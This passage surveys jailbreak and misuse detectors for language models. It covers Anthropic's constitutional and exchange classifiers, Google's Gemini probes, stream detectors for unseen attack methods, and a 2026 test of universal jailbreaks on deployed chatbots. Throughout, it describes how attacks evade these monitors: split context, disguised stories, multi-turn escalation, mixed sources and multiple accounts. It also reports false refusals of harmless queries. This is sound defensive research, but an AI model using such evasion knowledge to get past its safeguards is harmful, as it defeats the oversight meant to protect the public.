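| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B, threshold 0.5 | 69.7 | 71.2 | 6.8 |
| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B, threshold 0.9 | 64.7 | 59.5 | 3.7 |

Llama Guard detects direct requests very well but jailbreaks poorly, while the probe detects both about equally well. But the same Llama model, when simply asked, caught more direct requests than the probe with the higher threshold and about as many jailbreaks, with slightly more false alarms. The wording of the question can change such results considerably. For instructions hidden in other material, Fomin found that recall ranged from 11% to 93% across four wordings, and the wording with the highest recall also raised the most false alarms.

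## Detectors in production at Anthropic and Google

In academic tests, a probe usually has to classify a prompt by itself, and it often fails on prompts from a new source. A company that runs a chatbot can also check the reply, run several detectors in sequence and measure false alarms on real traffic. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google have both published accounts of detectors they developed for their own chatbots. Anthropic's detectors look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google's look for help with cyberattacks.

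### Written rules and two classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first system. It starts from a "constitution", a set of written rules about which content to allow and which to block. For example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas, according to Anthropic's blog post of the same name (2025).

The training data comes from a language model trained to be helpful but not to refuse. The model writes requests for each category in the rules, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Further steps translate or paraphrase this text, or rewrite it in the style of known jailbreaks. The model also invents new attacks from descriptions of known techniques. The rewriting should preserve the meaning, so each new version can keep the original's label, as in WildTeaming. To cover a new kind of harm, the company changes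 the rules and generates new data.

Anthropic trained two classifiers on this data, both of them language models. The input classifier checks the prompt. The output classifier checks the reply while the chatbot is still writing it. After each token t, it estimates the probability $p_t$ that the complete reply will be harmful, and the software stops the reply if $p_t$ goes above a threshold. For a training reply of T tokens, the loss is

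$$\mathcal L=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[y\log p_t+(1-y)\log(1-p_t)\big]+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{text}}$$

where y is 1 if the whole reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The last term is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, with weight λ, and it acts as a regulariser.

For an automated test, Sharma and colleagues applied combinations of known jailbreak techniques to ten questions about chemical weapons. They kept only the prompts that worked on a model with no safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 86% of the attacks without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The test included 5,681 attempts using techniques that hadn't been used to rewrite the training data, so familiar styles alone don't explain the result. However, the researchers chose the classifiers' thresholds using the same collection of jailbreaks, so the result is probably somewhat better than it would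 be on new ones.

The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, an increase Anthropic says was not statistically significant. The classifiers in that test covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues used the same method with rules for all four kinds of weapon, the classifiers wrongly refused about 1.74% of harmless queries in real traffic.

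### What human attackers found

Automated tests can include only attacks the testers thought of. Anthropic therefore also paid people to attack a prototype (red-teaming). It invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, and offered rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 of them actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours.

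They submitted 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives, but nine contained answers to more than six at that level. No report contained answers to more than five with the same detail as an unguarded model. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, so this test mainly shows that the method can resist skilled attackers when false alarms don't matter.

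Software developer Simon Willison wrote on his weblog that he was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal of the test. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic's reason is that making a weapon takes many steps, and a non-expert would need reliable help with nearly all of them. If each of ten steps has a 60% chance of a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This is a fair argument, but it assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker gets one try at each. An attacker who keeps trying different jailbreaks on the failed steps could do much better.

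In a public challenge held over a week in February 2025, 339 people tried to get a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got it to answer all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants had an automatic grader that told them whether an answer was detailed enough, and a real attacker would not have one. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could have updated them in a real product.

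### Judging the reply together with its prompt

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further tests of the first system, which found that attackers could exploit the separation between its two classifiers. For example, if the user defines "ingredient A" in the prompt, a reply about "ingredient A" may look harmless to a classifier that can't see the prompt.

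Their solution was an exchange classifier. It checks the prompt first, then checks the reply in batches of tokens as the chatbot writes it, always together with the prompt. If x is the prompt and $r_{1:t}$ the first t tokens of the reply, the two kinds of classifier estimate

$$\text{output classifier: }p(\text{harmful}\mid r_{1:t})\qquad\text{exchange classifier: }p(\text{harmful}\mid x,\,r_{1:t})$$

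The input classifier already worked well on whole exchanges, so the researchers did not need to train it specially for them. This setup used about 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers because a larger model now checked every reply.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the systems by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, which they define as attacks that got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on an older system with two separate classifiers, and two in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier. The rate fell by about half, but two vulnerabilities are too few to rule out chance. If the exchange classifier were no better than the older system, we would expect about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, and we would see two or fewer about a fifth of the time.

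### How a cheap first stage saves money

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so checking all of them with a large classifier is wasteful. In a two-stage system, a cheap detector checks everything and passes only suspicious conversations to the expensive one. If the stages cost $c_1$ and $c_2$ per conversation, and the first passes on a share q, the average cost is

$$c=c_1+q\,c_2$$

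In an example with invented numbers, an operator has 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful. The first stage uses 0.01 units of compute per conversation and passes on 98% of harmful conversations and 5% of harmless ones. The second stage uses 1 unit per conversation and refuses 90% of the harmful conversations it receives and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
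| All conversations | 100 | 999,900 |
| Passed to the second stage | 98 | 49,995 |
| Refused | 88 | 500 |

The two-stage system uses 10,000 + 50,093 = 60,093 units of compute, compared with 1,000,000 for running the second stage on everything. If the first stage could refuse requests, its 5% false-positive rate would be intolerable because it would turn away 50,000 harmless users. Instead, it sends them to the second stage, which refuses 500 of them. However, the second stage never receives the two harmful conversations that the first stage missed, so improving the second stage can't help catch them.

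In Anthropic's first version of this design, both stages were language models. The first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. By the formula, the two stages together used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that. The obvious way to save more was to find a first stage that used much less compute.

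### A probe as the first stage

A probe is well suited to this because it reads activations that the chatbot computes anyway. Cunningham and colleagues compare a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model with a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. The probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, and the classifier needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

Their probe uses activations from every layer. It computes a score for each token and averages the last 16, so one odd token is unlikely to set off an alarm. With $h_t$ for the activations at token t from all layers, the averaged score is

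$$\bar z_t=\frac1{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15}\big(w\cdot h_{t-k}+b\big)$$

Training such a probe is awkward because the labels apply to whole exchanges. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless paragraph, after which only one becomes harmful. An ordinary loss would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout that paragraph, since half of the examples with that opening have the label "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues instead give each position a weight that depends on its score:

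$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s}e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

With τ = 1 and three positions that score −4, −4 and 3, the last has a weight of 0.998. The probe can therefore score the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless with almost no penalty, as long as it gives a high score once the harm appears. In an exchange that is harmless throughout, any high score gets a large weight, so the loss strongly penalises false alarms.

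On about 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming, the probe detected attacks almost as well as a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two also made different mistakes. Combining them worked better than combining two text classifiers, probably because the activations contain information that is hard to recover from the text. The final system uses the probe alone as its first stage. For any exchange the probe passes on, the decision depends on both scores:

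$$z=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

### Cost, refusals and remaining weaknesses

In December 2025, Anthropic tried the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of it to the second stage. If the probe uses almost no compute, the two-stage formula gives 0.055, about an eighth of the 0.43 for the earlier design. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a post for general readers, estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the model if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

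| System | Compute (separate classifiers = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two language models in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from its first paper, a drop of 87%. The drop is smaller in the table, where the researchers' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic. The final system also refused more than the two designs before it. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. At that rate, the system refuses 500 queries per million, and if 100 of those million were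 harmful, at least 400 of the refusals would be mistakes.

Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which gives the system the lowest rate in the table. At the previous design's rate, we would expect 1.7 in the same number of attempts, and this difference is too small to show that adding the probe made the system more robust. The results suggest that the very large saving in compute didn't make the system much weaker.

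Paid volunteers may also miss what better-equipped attackers can find. No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the previous design that drew out answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, but experts outside the programme found some using automated tools and substantial effort. Government testers also built an automated system that produced a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that an automatically optimised attack could get past the deployed exchange classifier on nearly all test prompts, with little loss in answer quality.

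### Google's probes for cyber misuse

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The paper's findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini. Unlike Anthropic's system, these probes check only the prompt.

Cyber misuse is hard to detect because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. Someone who wants to know how a famous breach worked may be planning another one or writing a security course. The researchers therefore included harmless security questions in training and testing, and had security experts label the short ones.

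The probes also had to work on very long prompts. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, so a user can paste in whole codebases along with one short request. Training on such prompts is expensive because their activations don't fit in the chips' memory. In one comparison, including them made training cost 22 times as much. Kramár and colleagues therefore wanted a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

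### Why averaging fails on a long prompt

A probe scores each token, then pools these scores into one for the whole prompt. The simplest way to pool them is to take the average. Suppose each token of a 30-token harmful request scores 10, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt with a positive average. If the prompt contains 30 other tokens, the average is (300 − 30)/60 = 4.5, and the probe flags it. If the prompt instead contains 900,000 tokens of code, the average is almost exactly −1, and the probe misses the same request. A perplexity filter on the whole prompt can miss a short suffix for the same reason.

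Attention pooling gives some tokens more weight than others. If $s_j$ is the score of token j and $a_j$ a second number that the probe computes to measure the token's importance, the pooled score is

$$f=\frac{\sum_j e^{a_j}s_j}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

If $a_j$ is 5 for tokens in the request and 0 for all others, each request token has 148 times the weight of an ordinary token. The short prompt then scores 9.9. In the long prompt, 900,000 ordinary tokens still outweigh the request's 30, and the score is −0.95. Attention therefore raises the prompt length at which the probe fails but doesn't remove the problem, unless the probe has learned from long prompts how large the differences in weight need to be.

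Taking the maximum does remove it, because the highest token score is 10 however much code surrounds the request. But it also causes more false alarms on long prompts, which have more chances to produce one misleading high score. Windowed perplexity filters have the same problem. One probe that used maxima flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

The design that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise. It applies attention pooling within a window of ten tokens, moves the window through the prompt and keeps the highest result:

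$$f=\max_t\ \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}e^{a_j}s_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}e^{a_j}}$$

A request that fills a window gets a high score regardless of the rest of the prompt, while a single odd token usually produces a high score only if it outweighs the tokens around it. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to test about 2,500 probe designs. This search also led to maximum pooling, and its best design performed about as well as the researchers' own.

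### Results on each kind of prompt

The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that received the prompt and instructions to classify it. The first five rows give the percentage of attacks missed, and the last four give the percentage of harmless prompts flagged.

| Prompts | Probe, average | Probe, attention | Probe, selected design | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
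| Direct requests, missed | 13.7 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Requests in long prompts, missed | 99.1 | 87.9 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Multi-turn attacks, missed | 63.3 | 35.9 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Known jailbreaks, missed | 70.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Requests rewritten as stories, missed | 47.6 | 43.4 | 42.5 | 20.7 |
| Ordinary coding prompts, flagged | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Harmless security questions, flagged | 11.4 | 10.1 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
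| Harmless multi-turn security chats, flagged | 8.2 | 3.3 | 11.5 | 19.7 |
| Harmless long prompts, flagged | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

The selected design was meant to catch harmful requests in long prompts, and it largely does. It missed 3% of them despite having no long prompts in its training data, while averaging missed 99%. An attention probe trained on long prompts missed 1.3%, with about the same rate of false alarms on harmless long prompts.

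Multi-turn attacks are still a weakness. They begin with innocent or ambiguous questions and become openly malicious later. The training data had only 41 of these conversations, which may explain some of the misses, but Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.5% without any such training.

The known jailbreaks are fixed changes to the text of a request, such as adding a GCG suffix. The selected probe missed a smaller share of these jailbreaks than of the original direct requests. This may be because the change leaves the request readable and adds odd text that raises the highest score, though averaging would dilute that signal. The probe missed 42.5% of requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, so not all jailbreaks are easy to detect.

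These rewrites came from a simple procedure that made one attempt at each. Kramár and colleagues first tried a method like PAIR, which gave the attacker model feedback for up to ten turns, but it did no better than the same number of independent first attempts. They say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the detector.

One of the other probes missed only 3.9% of the rewritten requests, but at a threshold where it also flagged 44% of harmless long prompts, which is too many for Google to accept. Google's measure of overall error weights a mistake on ordinary harmless prompts ten times as heavily as a missed attack because real attacks are rare. A probe can therefore have a low overall error and still miss many disguised requests.

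### Combining the probe with a language model

On this measure, the selected probe had an error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Flash and Pro did better than every probe in the reported results, although Kramár and colleagues write that another of their probes beat all the language models. The selected probe's advantage is its cost, which is less than one ten-thousandth of the language model's.

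They then combined the two with a pair of thresholds on the probe's score f:

$$\text{decision}=\begin{cases}\text{harmless}&\text{if }f\le\tau_1\\ \text{ask the language model}&\text{if }\tau_1<f<\tau_2\\ \text{attack}&\text{if }f\ge\tau_2\end{cases}$$

The combination had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. It can do better than either the probe or the language model alone because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong, especially when the probe's score is extreme. The researchers warn that the error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. The paper gives the share of prompts that go to the language model as 8% in one place and about 3% in another, but the saving would be large in either case.

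Anthropic's probe can clear an exchange alone but can't block one, because every high score leads to a second check. Google's probe can also block an exchange alone, which saves some calls to the language model when the probe is confident but leaves confident false alarms uncorrected. Anthropic's arrangement seems safer for users in this domain, because harmless security questions look so much like attacks.

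### Whether the exchange makes the distinction unnecessary

An exchange classifier labels each exchange as either harmful or harmless. If a direct request and its disguised version both succeed, they produce much the same reply, so an operator who only wants to block harmful answers doesn't need a separate label for jailbreaks.

That is mostly due to the choice of label, though, rather than to the exchange. Google's probe takes only the prompt as input, and it also has one label for direct requests and jailbreaks. The exchange does add evidence. If the request was scrambled or split up, the reply may show plainly what the prompt concealed, and if the reply is in code, the prompt may contain the key.

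The wording of the prompt still affects how well a single-label detector works. Google's selected probe missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks, 8.6% of direct requests and 42.5% of rewritten ones. Anthropic's classifiers needed training examples in many jailbreak styles, and their accuracy generally improved as the researchers added more kinds of rewriting. Neither of Anthropic's papers gives a separate recall for direct requests, so we can't tell whether classifiers that judge the exchange detect direct requests and jailbreaks equally well.

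Judging the exchange may also help less with cyberattacks than with weapons. Detailed instructions for making a nerve agent are harmful in nearly any conversation, but an explanation of a software flaw could be useful to a defender. In that case, the reply adds little evidence of the user's purpose beyond what is already in the prompt. Kramár and colleagues leave probes on the model's replies to future work, so there is no direct test of this yet.

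An operator may also want to know who is attacking the system, but a harm label does little to show this. A detector can give the same label to someone who openly asks one forbidden question and someone running an automated search for a jailbreak. The second is a much greater concern because the search may eventually produce a prompt that the detector misses.

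## Recognising a new attack from a stream of prompts

The detectors described so far judge one prompt or exchange at a time. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, instead test whether the recent prompts in a series of attacks come from a method the defender has never seen. An alarm means that the existing detectors may be missing something, and that it is time to collect examples and retrain the detectors. It doesn't mean that any particular prompt is harmful.

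Qian and colleagues define a source as an attack method used on a particular model. They tested eleven, including GCG, PAIR, TAP, handwritten jailbreaks, direct requests and AutoDAN-Turbo, an agent that works out jailbreak strategies for itself. They treat the difference between a direct request and a jailbreak like the difference between any two attack methods, so a run of direct requests should cause an alarm if the detector has no examples of them, but not if it does.

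### How far a prompt is from each known attack

The main detector, Persist-3, requires the activations of the model under attack and example prompts from every known source. It reduces each prompt's activations to at most 32 numbers, then computes the squared Mahalanobis distance $S_k(x)$ from the prompt to the average of each source k, much as RTV does with its two groups.

The same distance can be ordinary for one source and extreme for another. Persist-3 therefore compares it with the distances of n calibration prompts, which are further examples from the same source. The result is a conformal p-value:

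$$p_k(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i: S_k(x_i)\ge S_k(x)\}}{n+1}$$

Suppose there are 99 calibration prompts and one of them is at least as far from the average as the new prompt. Then p = 2/100, and the evidence against the source is −ln 0.02, or 3.9. If no calibration prompt were as far away, the evidence would be 4.6, the maximum possible with 99 calibration prompts.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains this kind of calculation as a hypothesis test. A prompt that comes from the source has at most a 2% chance of a p-value of 0.02 or less, whatever the distribution of the distances. But this guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the defender might have drawn. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) points out that an unlucky set can distort every later p-value. The errors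 add up when a test combines many p-values. In a standard test meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate, the rate rises to 20.5% with three times as many test points as calibration points. Persist-3 should be less affected, because it combines only ten prompts at a time and sets its threshold by trial on known attacks.

### Ten prompts and three crossings

Any single prompt can be unusual by chance, so Persist-3 averages the evidence against each source over the last ten prompts. It then takes the lowest of these averages:

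$$C_t=\min_k\ \frac1{10}\sum_{r=t-9}^{t}-\ln p_k(x_r)$$

The average is about 1 for the prompts' true source. The minimum is needed because GCG prompts give strong evidence against PAIR, even when the defender knows both. A high minimum means that no single known source fits the ten prompts. Persist-3 raises an alarm when $C_t$ is at or above a threshold for three prompts in a row. The threshold is about 2.4 or 2.6, depending on the test.

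The table shows an invented case in which the attacker switches from GCG to PAIR, both known attacks. Each prompt gives evidence of 1 against the attack that produced it and 4 against the other.

| PAIR prompts among the last ten | Average against GCG | Average against PAIR | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
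| 10 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The minimum crosses the threshold of 2.4 only once, so there is no alarm. An unseen method that gave 3 against GCG and 4 against PAIR would bring the minimum to 3 and keep it there.

Real prompts vary more than this, so a switch between known sources sometimes causes a false alarm. Once 12 prompts from the new source have arrived, the old source no longer affects the decision. In one test with 10,640 such switches, 507 caused a false alarm, always within the first 11 prompts after the switch.

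### A version that remembers everything

Qian and colleagues compared Persist-3 with SR-DKW, which accumulates evidence over the whole stream. For each prompt it takes the p-value of the best-fitting source and adds a safety margin to allow for an unlucky calibration set. With ten sources and 99 calibration prompts each, the margin is about 0.17. If $\tilde p_t$ is the result, the running total is

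$$R_t=(1+R_{t-1})\,\big(1+\lambda(1-2\tilde p_t)\big)$$

where λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose every prompt has a p-value of 0.23. The evidence in Persist-3 is then 1.5 per prompt, which never reaches the threshold however long the attack lasts. In SR-DKW, the margin raises each p-value to 0.4, and with λ = 1 the total is 31 after ten prompts and 224 after twenty. Weak evidence can therefore set off an alarm if there is enough of it.

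The main test used streams of 1,000 attack prompts that switched source halfway. The researchers used four open models and held out one method at a time. Persist-3 detected 45.8% of the switches to an unseen source and SR-DKW 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm on any of the 1,835 streams that stayed with one known source. The 95% intervals are wide and overlap (33.5% to 62.7% for Persist-3 and 49.0% to 79.3% for SR-DKW), since only eleven methods could be held out. But SR-DKW's rate fell to 37.7% when the researchers limited its memory to ten prompts, which is good evidence that the long memory helps.

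SR-DKW's long memory always retains some information about the old source, so its false alarms can build up. In a separate test with fixed thresholds, it raised false alarms on none of the 40-prompt streams but on 14.8% of the 1,000-prompt streams, compared with 1.0% for Persist-3 at the longer length. An operator monitoring an endless stream would probably have to reset SR-DKW from time to time.

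Both detectors rely on the new method differing from all the old ones. For Persist-3, a method's distance from its nearest known source correlated at 0.98 with how often the detector found it. Some of this correlation arises because both figures come from the same p-values. Missing a new attack that resembles a known one may matter less if defences against the known attack also stop the new one, but whether they do would need a separate test.

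### What an alarm adds to a guardrail

The researchers then replayed recorded attacks on Llama-2 while an ordinary detector checked each prompt. After an alarm from Persist-3 or SR-DKW, every later prompt in the stream received a stricter review. The table shows the share of originally successful attacks that each combination intercepted.

| Prompt detector | Alone | With Persist-3 | With SR-DKW |
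|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 39.7% | 47.1% | 49.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 30.4% | 37.4% | 40.0% |

The gains of 7 to 10 points are less impressive than they look. Reviewing more prompts can't reduce the number of interceptions, and the researchers assume review always prevents the harm. Only 5 to 8 of every 100 extra prompts sent to review would have produced a harmful answer.

A rough calculation suggests that choosing extra prompts for review at random would have worked about as well as Persist-3. The streams contained 29,200 prompts, including 1,047 successful attacks that MTK missed. On streams of known attacks, MTK flagged 62% of prompts. If it flagged the same share here, it left about 11,000 prompts unflagged, and 9.5% of those were successful attacks. Of the extra prompts that Persist-3 sent to review, 7.3% were successful attacks. For PromptGuard 2, the same calculation gives 6.1% for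 random selection and 5.3% for Persist-3.

Qian and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't compared their detectors with other triggers set to the same alarm rate. On this evidence, an alarm is more useful as a sign of a new attack method than as a way to choose which prompts to review.

### What the stream has to look like

Every prompt in these tests is an attempt to get harmful help. Ordinary prompts, such as a request for a soup recipe, resemble none of the known attacks, so they would probably set off the alarm too. The operator would have to filter out harmless prompts first, and a filter that recognises only known attacks could remove new attacks too. Treating harmless prompts as another known source wouldn't solve this, because if one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, ten consecutive prompts will almost never include two attacks.

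Persist-3 also relies on attacks arriving from one source at a time. It raised a false alarm in 2.7% of streams that alternated between known sources every 40 prompts, and in 61% of those that alternated every five. A popular chatbot receives prompts from many attackers at once, so its combined traffic would be more like the second case. Mixing attack methods can also make an unseen method harder to detect.

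Giving each account its own stream would help, but only if an attacker's prompts stay in one account. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) notes the same weakness in its own defence, and suggests that companies make disposable accounts harder to create, for instance through stronger identity or payment checks. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that groups related activity from different accounts and sends the rare suspicious group to a language model. When attacks were spread over many accounts, it caught them earlier and with higher recall than a comparable monitor without memory of past activity. Determined attackers can still hide some of the evidence. Persist-3 might work better on these groups of related activity than on raw traffic, though nobody appears to have tried it.

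### How quickly a detector goes out of date

A warning about new attacks is useful only if detectors get worse as attacks change. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured this in *JailbreaksOverTime*, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts came from WildChat. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakHub, and the researchers checked and relabelled these by hand.

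The other 3,000 are simulated using archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people posted and voted on jailbreak templates. The copies record the votes over time. For each day, the researchers drew ten templates at random. Half the time they favoured templates with the most votes, as a novice might, and half the time those gaining votes fastest, as an experienced user might. They put a different harmful request into each template.

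A detector based on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, trained only on the first month of prompts, missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Its performance fell much less than that of probes tested on prompts from a new collection, probably because most of the jailbreaks came from only 76 templates and popular ones kept reappearing.

Retraining the detector every week gave a recall of 99.7% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 95.8% without retraining. Recall was the same whether the detector was retrained on correct labels or on its own. To retrain it on its own labels, the researchers had each week's detector label the new prompts, then trained the next one on all the labels so far.

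Retraining the detector on its own labels helped only when the first detector had enough correctly labelled data. When it had one week of such data instead of a month, retraining on its own labels gave a recall of 97.5% at a 1% false-positive rate, slightly worse than not retraining at all (98.0%). Retraining on correct labels gave 99.8%. The method could work less well on real traffic, where jailbreaks may be much rarer than in this dataset, which has about one in every six prompts. If jailbreaks are very rare, most of the prompts that the detector labels as jailbreaks would be harmless, and the next detector would learn from those mistakes.

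### Testing what a suspected jailbreak can do

Self-labelling also fails if the first detector doesn't recognise a new attack at all. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second system, active monitoring, which tests what a prompt does to a model. For each prompt that got a harmful answer, a language model separates the harmful request from the text around it. The system then replaces that request with ten others, each about a different kind of harm. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the system labels the surrounding text as a jailbreak.

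This test helps tell jailbreaks from direct requests. If a model answers the openly worded parcel request, it should still refuse most of the ten replacements, because there is no disguise to reuse. The test fails when the model is so poorly trained that it answers them anyway, which caused some false alarms.

Active monitoring found 95.9% of the successful jailbreaks in the dataset at a 1% false-positive rate, fewer than the retrained detector found. It did much better than the retrained detector on two automated attacks that don't appear in the dataset. Among prompts that got a harmful answer, it caught 79% of those from GCG and 51% of those from genetic AutoDAN. The retrained detector, which updates itself every week on handwritten jailbreaks, caught only 14% and 10%.

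### From one example to a new detector

Once someone has found a new attack, retraining can be quick. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) gave a language model one successful example from each of six attack strategies, had it write about 1,000 similar prompts per strategy, and retrained Llama Guard 2 on them. Attack success fell by an average of 99.6% on the same strategies and 93.6% on new variants of them, with only a small increase in refusals of harmless prompts. The experiment assumes that the company can identify successful jailbreaks afterwards.

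The security company Sangfor has used a similar process in its guard model since April 2026. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026) reports that staff spend about two hours confirming a new threat and collecting at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless prompts of that kind, and the system keeps all the prompts that are difficult for the current detector, plus some easy ones. A new version is ready in 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. The system handled 14 of 15 new threats in two months and failed on an attack in a language its models write poorly.

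As with WildGuard, the harmless examples matter too. Before retraining, the detector caught 97.4% of harmful requests in one new style of role-play, but it also flagged 66.9% of the harmless ones. Retraining cut false alarms to 1.7% and left recall almost unchanged. The detector had also missed most requests that help people gamble, a topic it had no training on, and retraining raised recall there from 42.6% to 98.9%. These are the company's own tests, though the prompts came mostly from real traffic.

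Openly worded requests on a new topic are hard to notice because their form is ordinary. Sangfor's system looks for them by measuring how far each conversation's meaning is from the training data. It groups the most distant conversations and shows staff any group of at least 30. Unlike Persist-3, it can do this on ordinary traffic. The company still relies on customer reports, its own attack exercises, research papers and security forums to find new jailbreak techniques, because it considers automatic detection too unreliable.

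## Attack searches on deployed models in 2026

Outside testers usually can't run a company's detectors separately, so they can only send prompts to the finished product and check whether any get harmful answers. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI security, tested leading models from four companies this way in June and July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

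### 1,500 attacks from 67 techniques

Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. They adapted the techniques because companies tend to block the exact prompts that circulate. Some techniques carry the harmful request, for instance inside a document with gaps to fill. Others add a persona, encode the text or send a fixed follow-up message. A program combined the techniques into complete attacks. More than 100 million combinations are valid, so the researchers tested 1,000 random ones and 500 that an experienced red-teamer had chosen.

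The attacks used 360 harmful requests, 72 each about chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. Half are openly harmful. The other half are for technical details, with no stated purpose, and outside experts reviewed these requests to check that they had little legitimate use.

An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of a domain's 72 requests (75%). To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it failed on more than four. An attack that works on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of passing this check, so the check should have discarded few universal jailbreaks.

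| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Direct requests answered, of 360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The totals are 448 for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of these came from the expert's attacks, 77% of which were universal in at least one domain on Grok 4.5. The expert kept reusing techniques that had worked well, so many of the 448 share techniques, and Grok 4.5 has far fewer than 448 separate weaknesses.

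### Direct requests refused, jailbreaks answered

The last column of the table comes from a baseline test without any jailbreak. The researchers sent each request ten times and counted it as answered if any of the ten replies was harmful. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each answered only one request in 360, so they would have looked equally safe in a test with direct requests alone, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had 249 universal jailbreaks and GPT-5.6 Sol had none.

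Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 also recognised the harm when the researchers asked them to label the 360 requests: Gemini labelled every request harmful or blocked it, and Grok did so for all but one. Their failures on jailbreaks therefore come from the disguise, or from the pressure to comply that it adds, rather than from a looser idea of what is harmful.

Timm and colleagues also recorded how often the company's software blocked a direct request before the model wrote anything. The table gives the percentage blocked, averaged over the two kinds of request.

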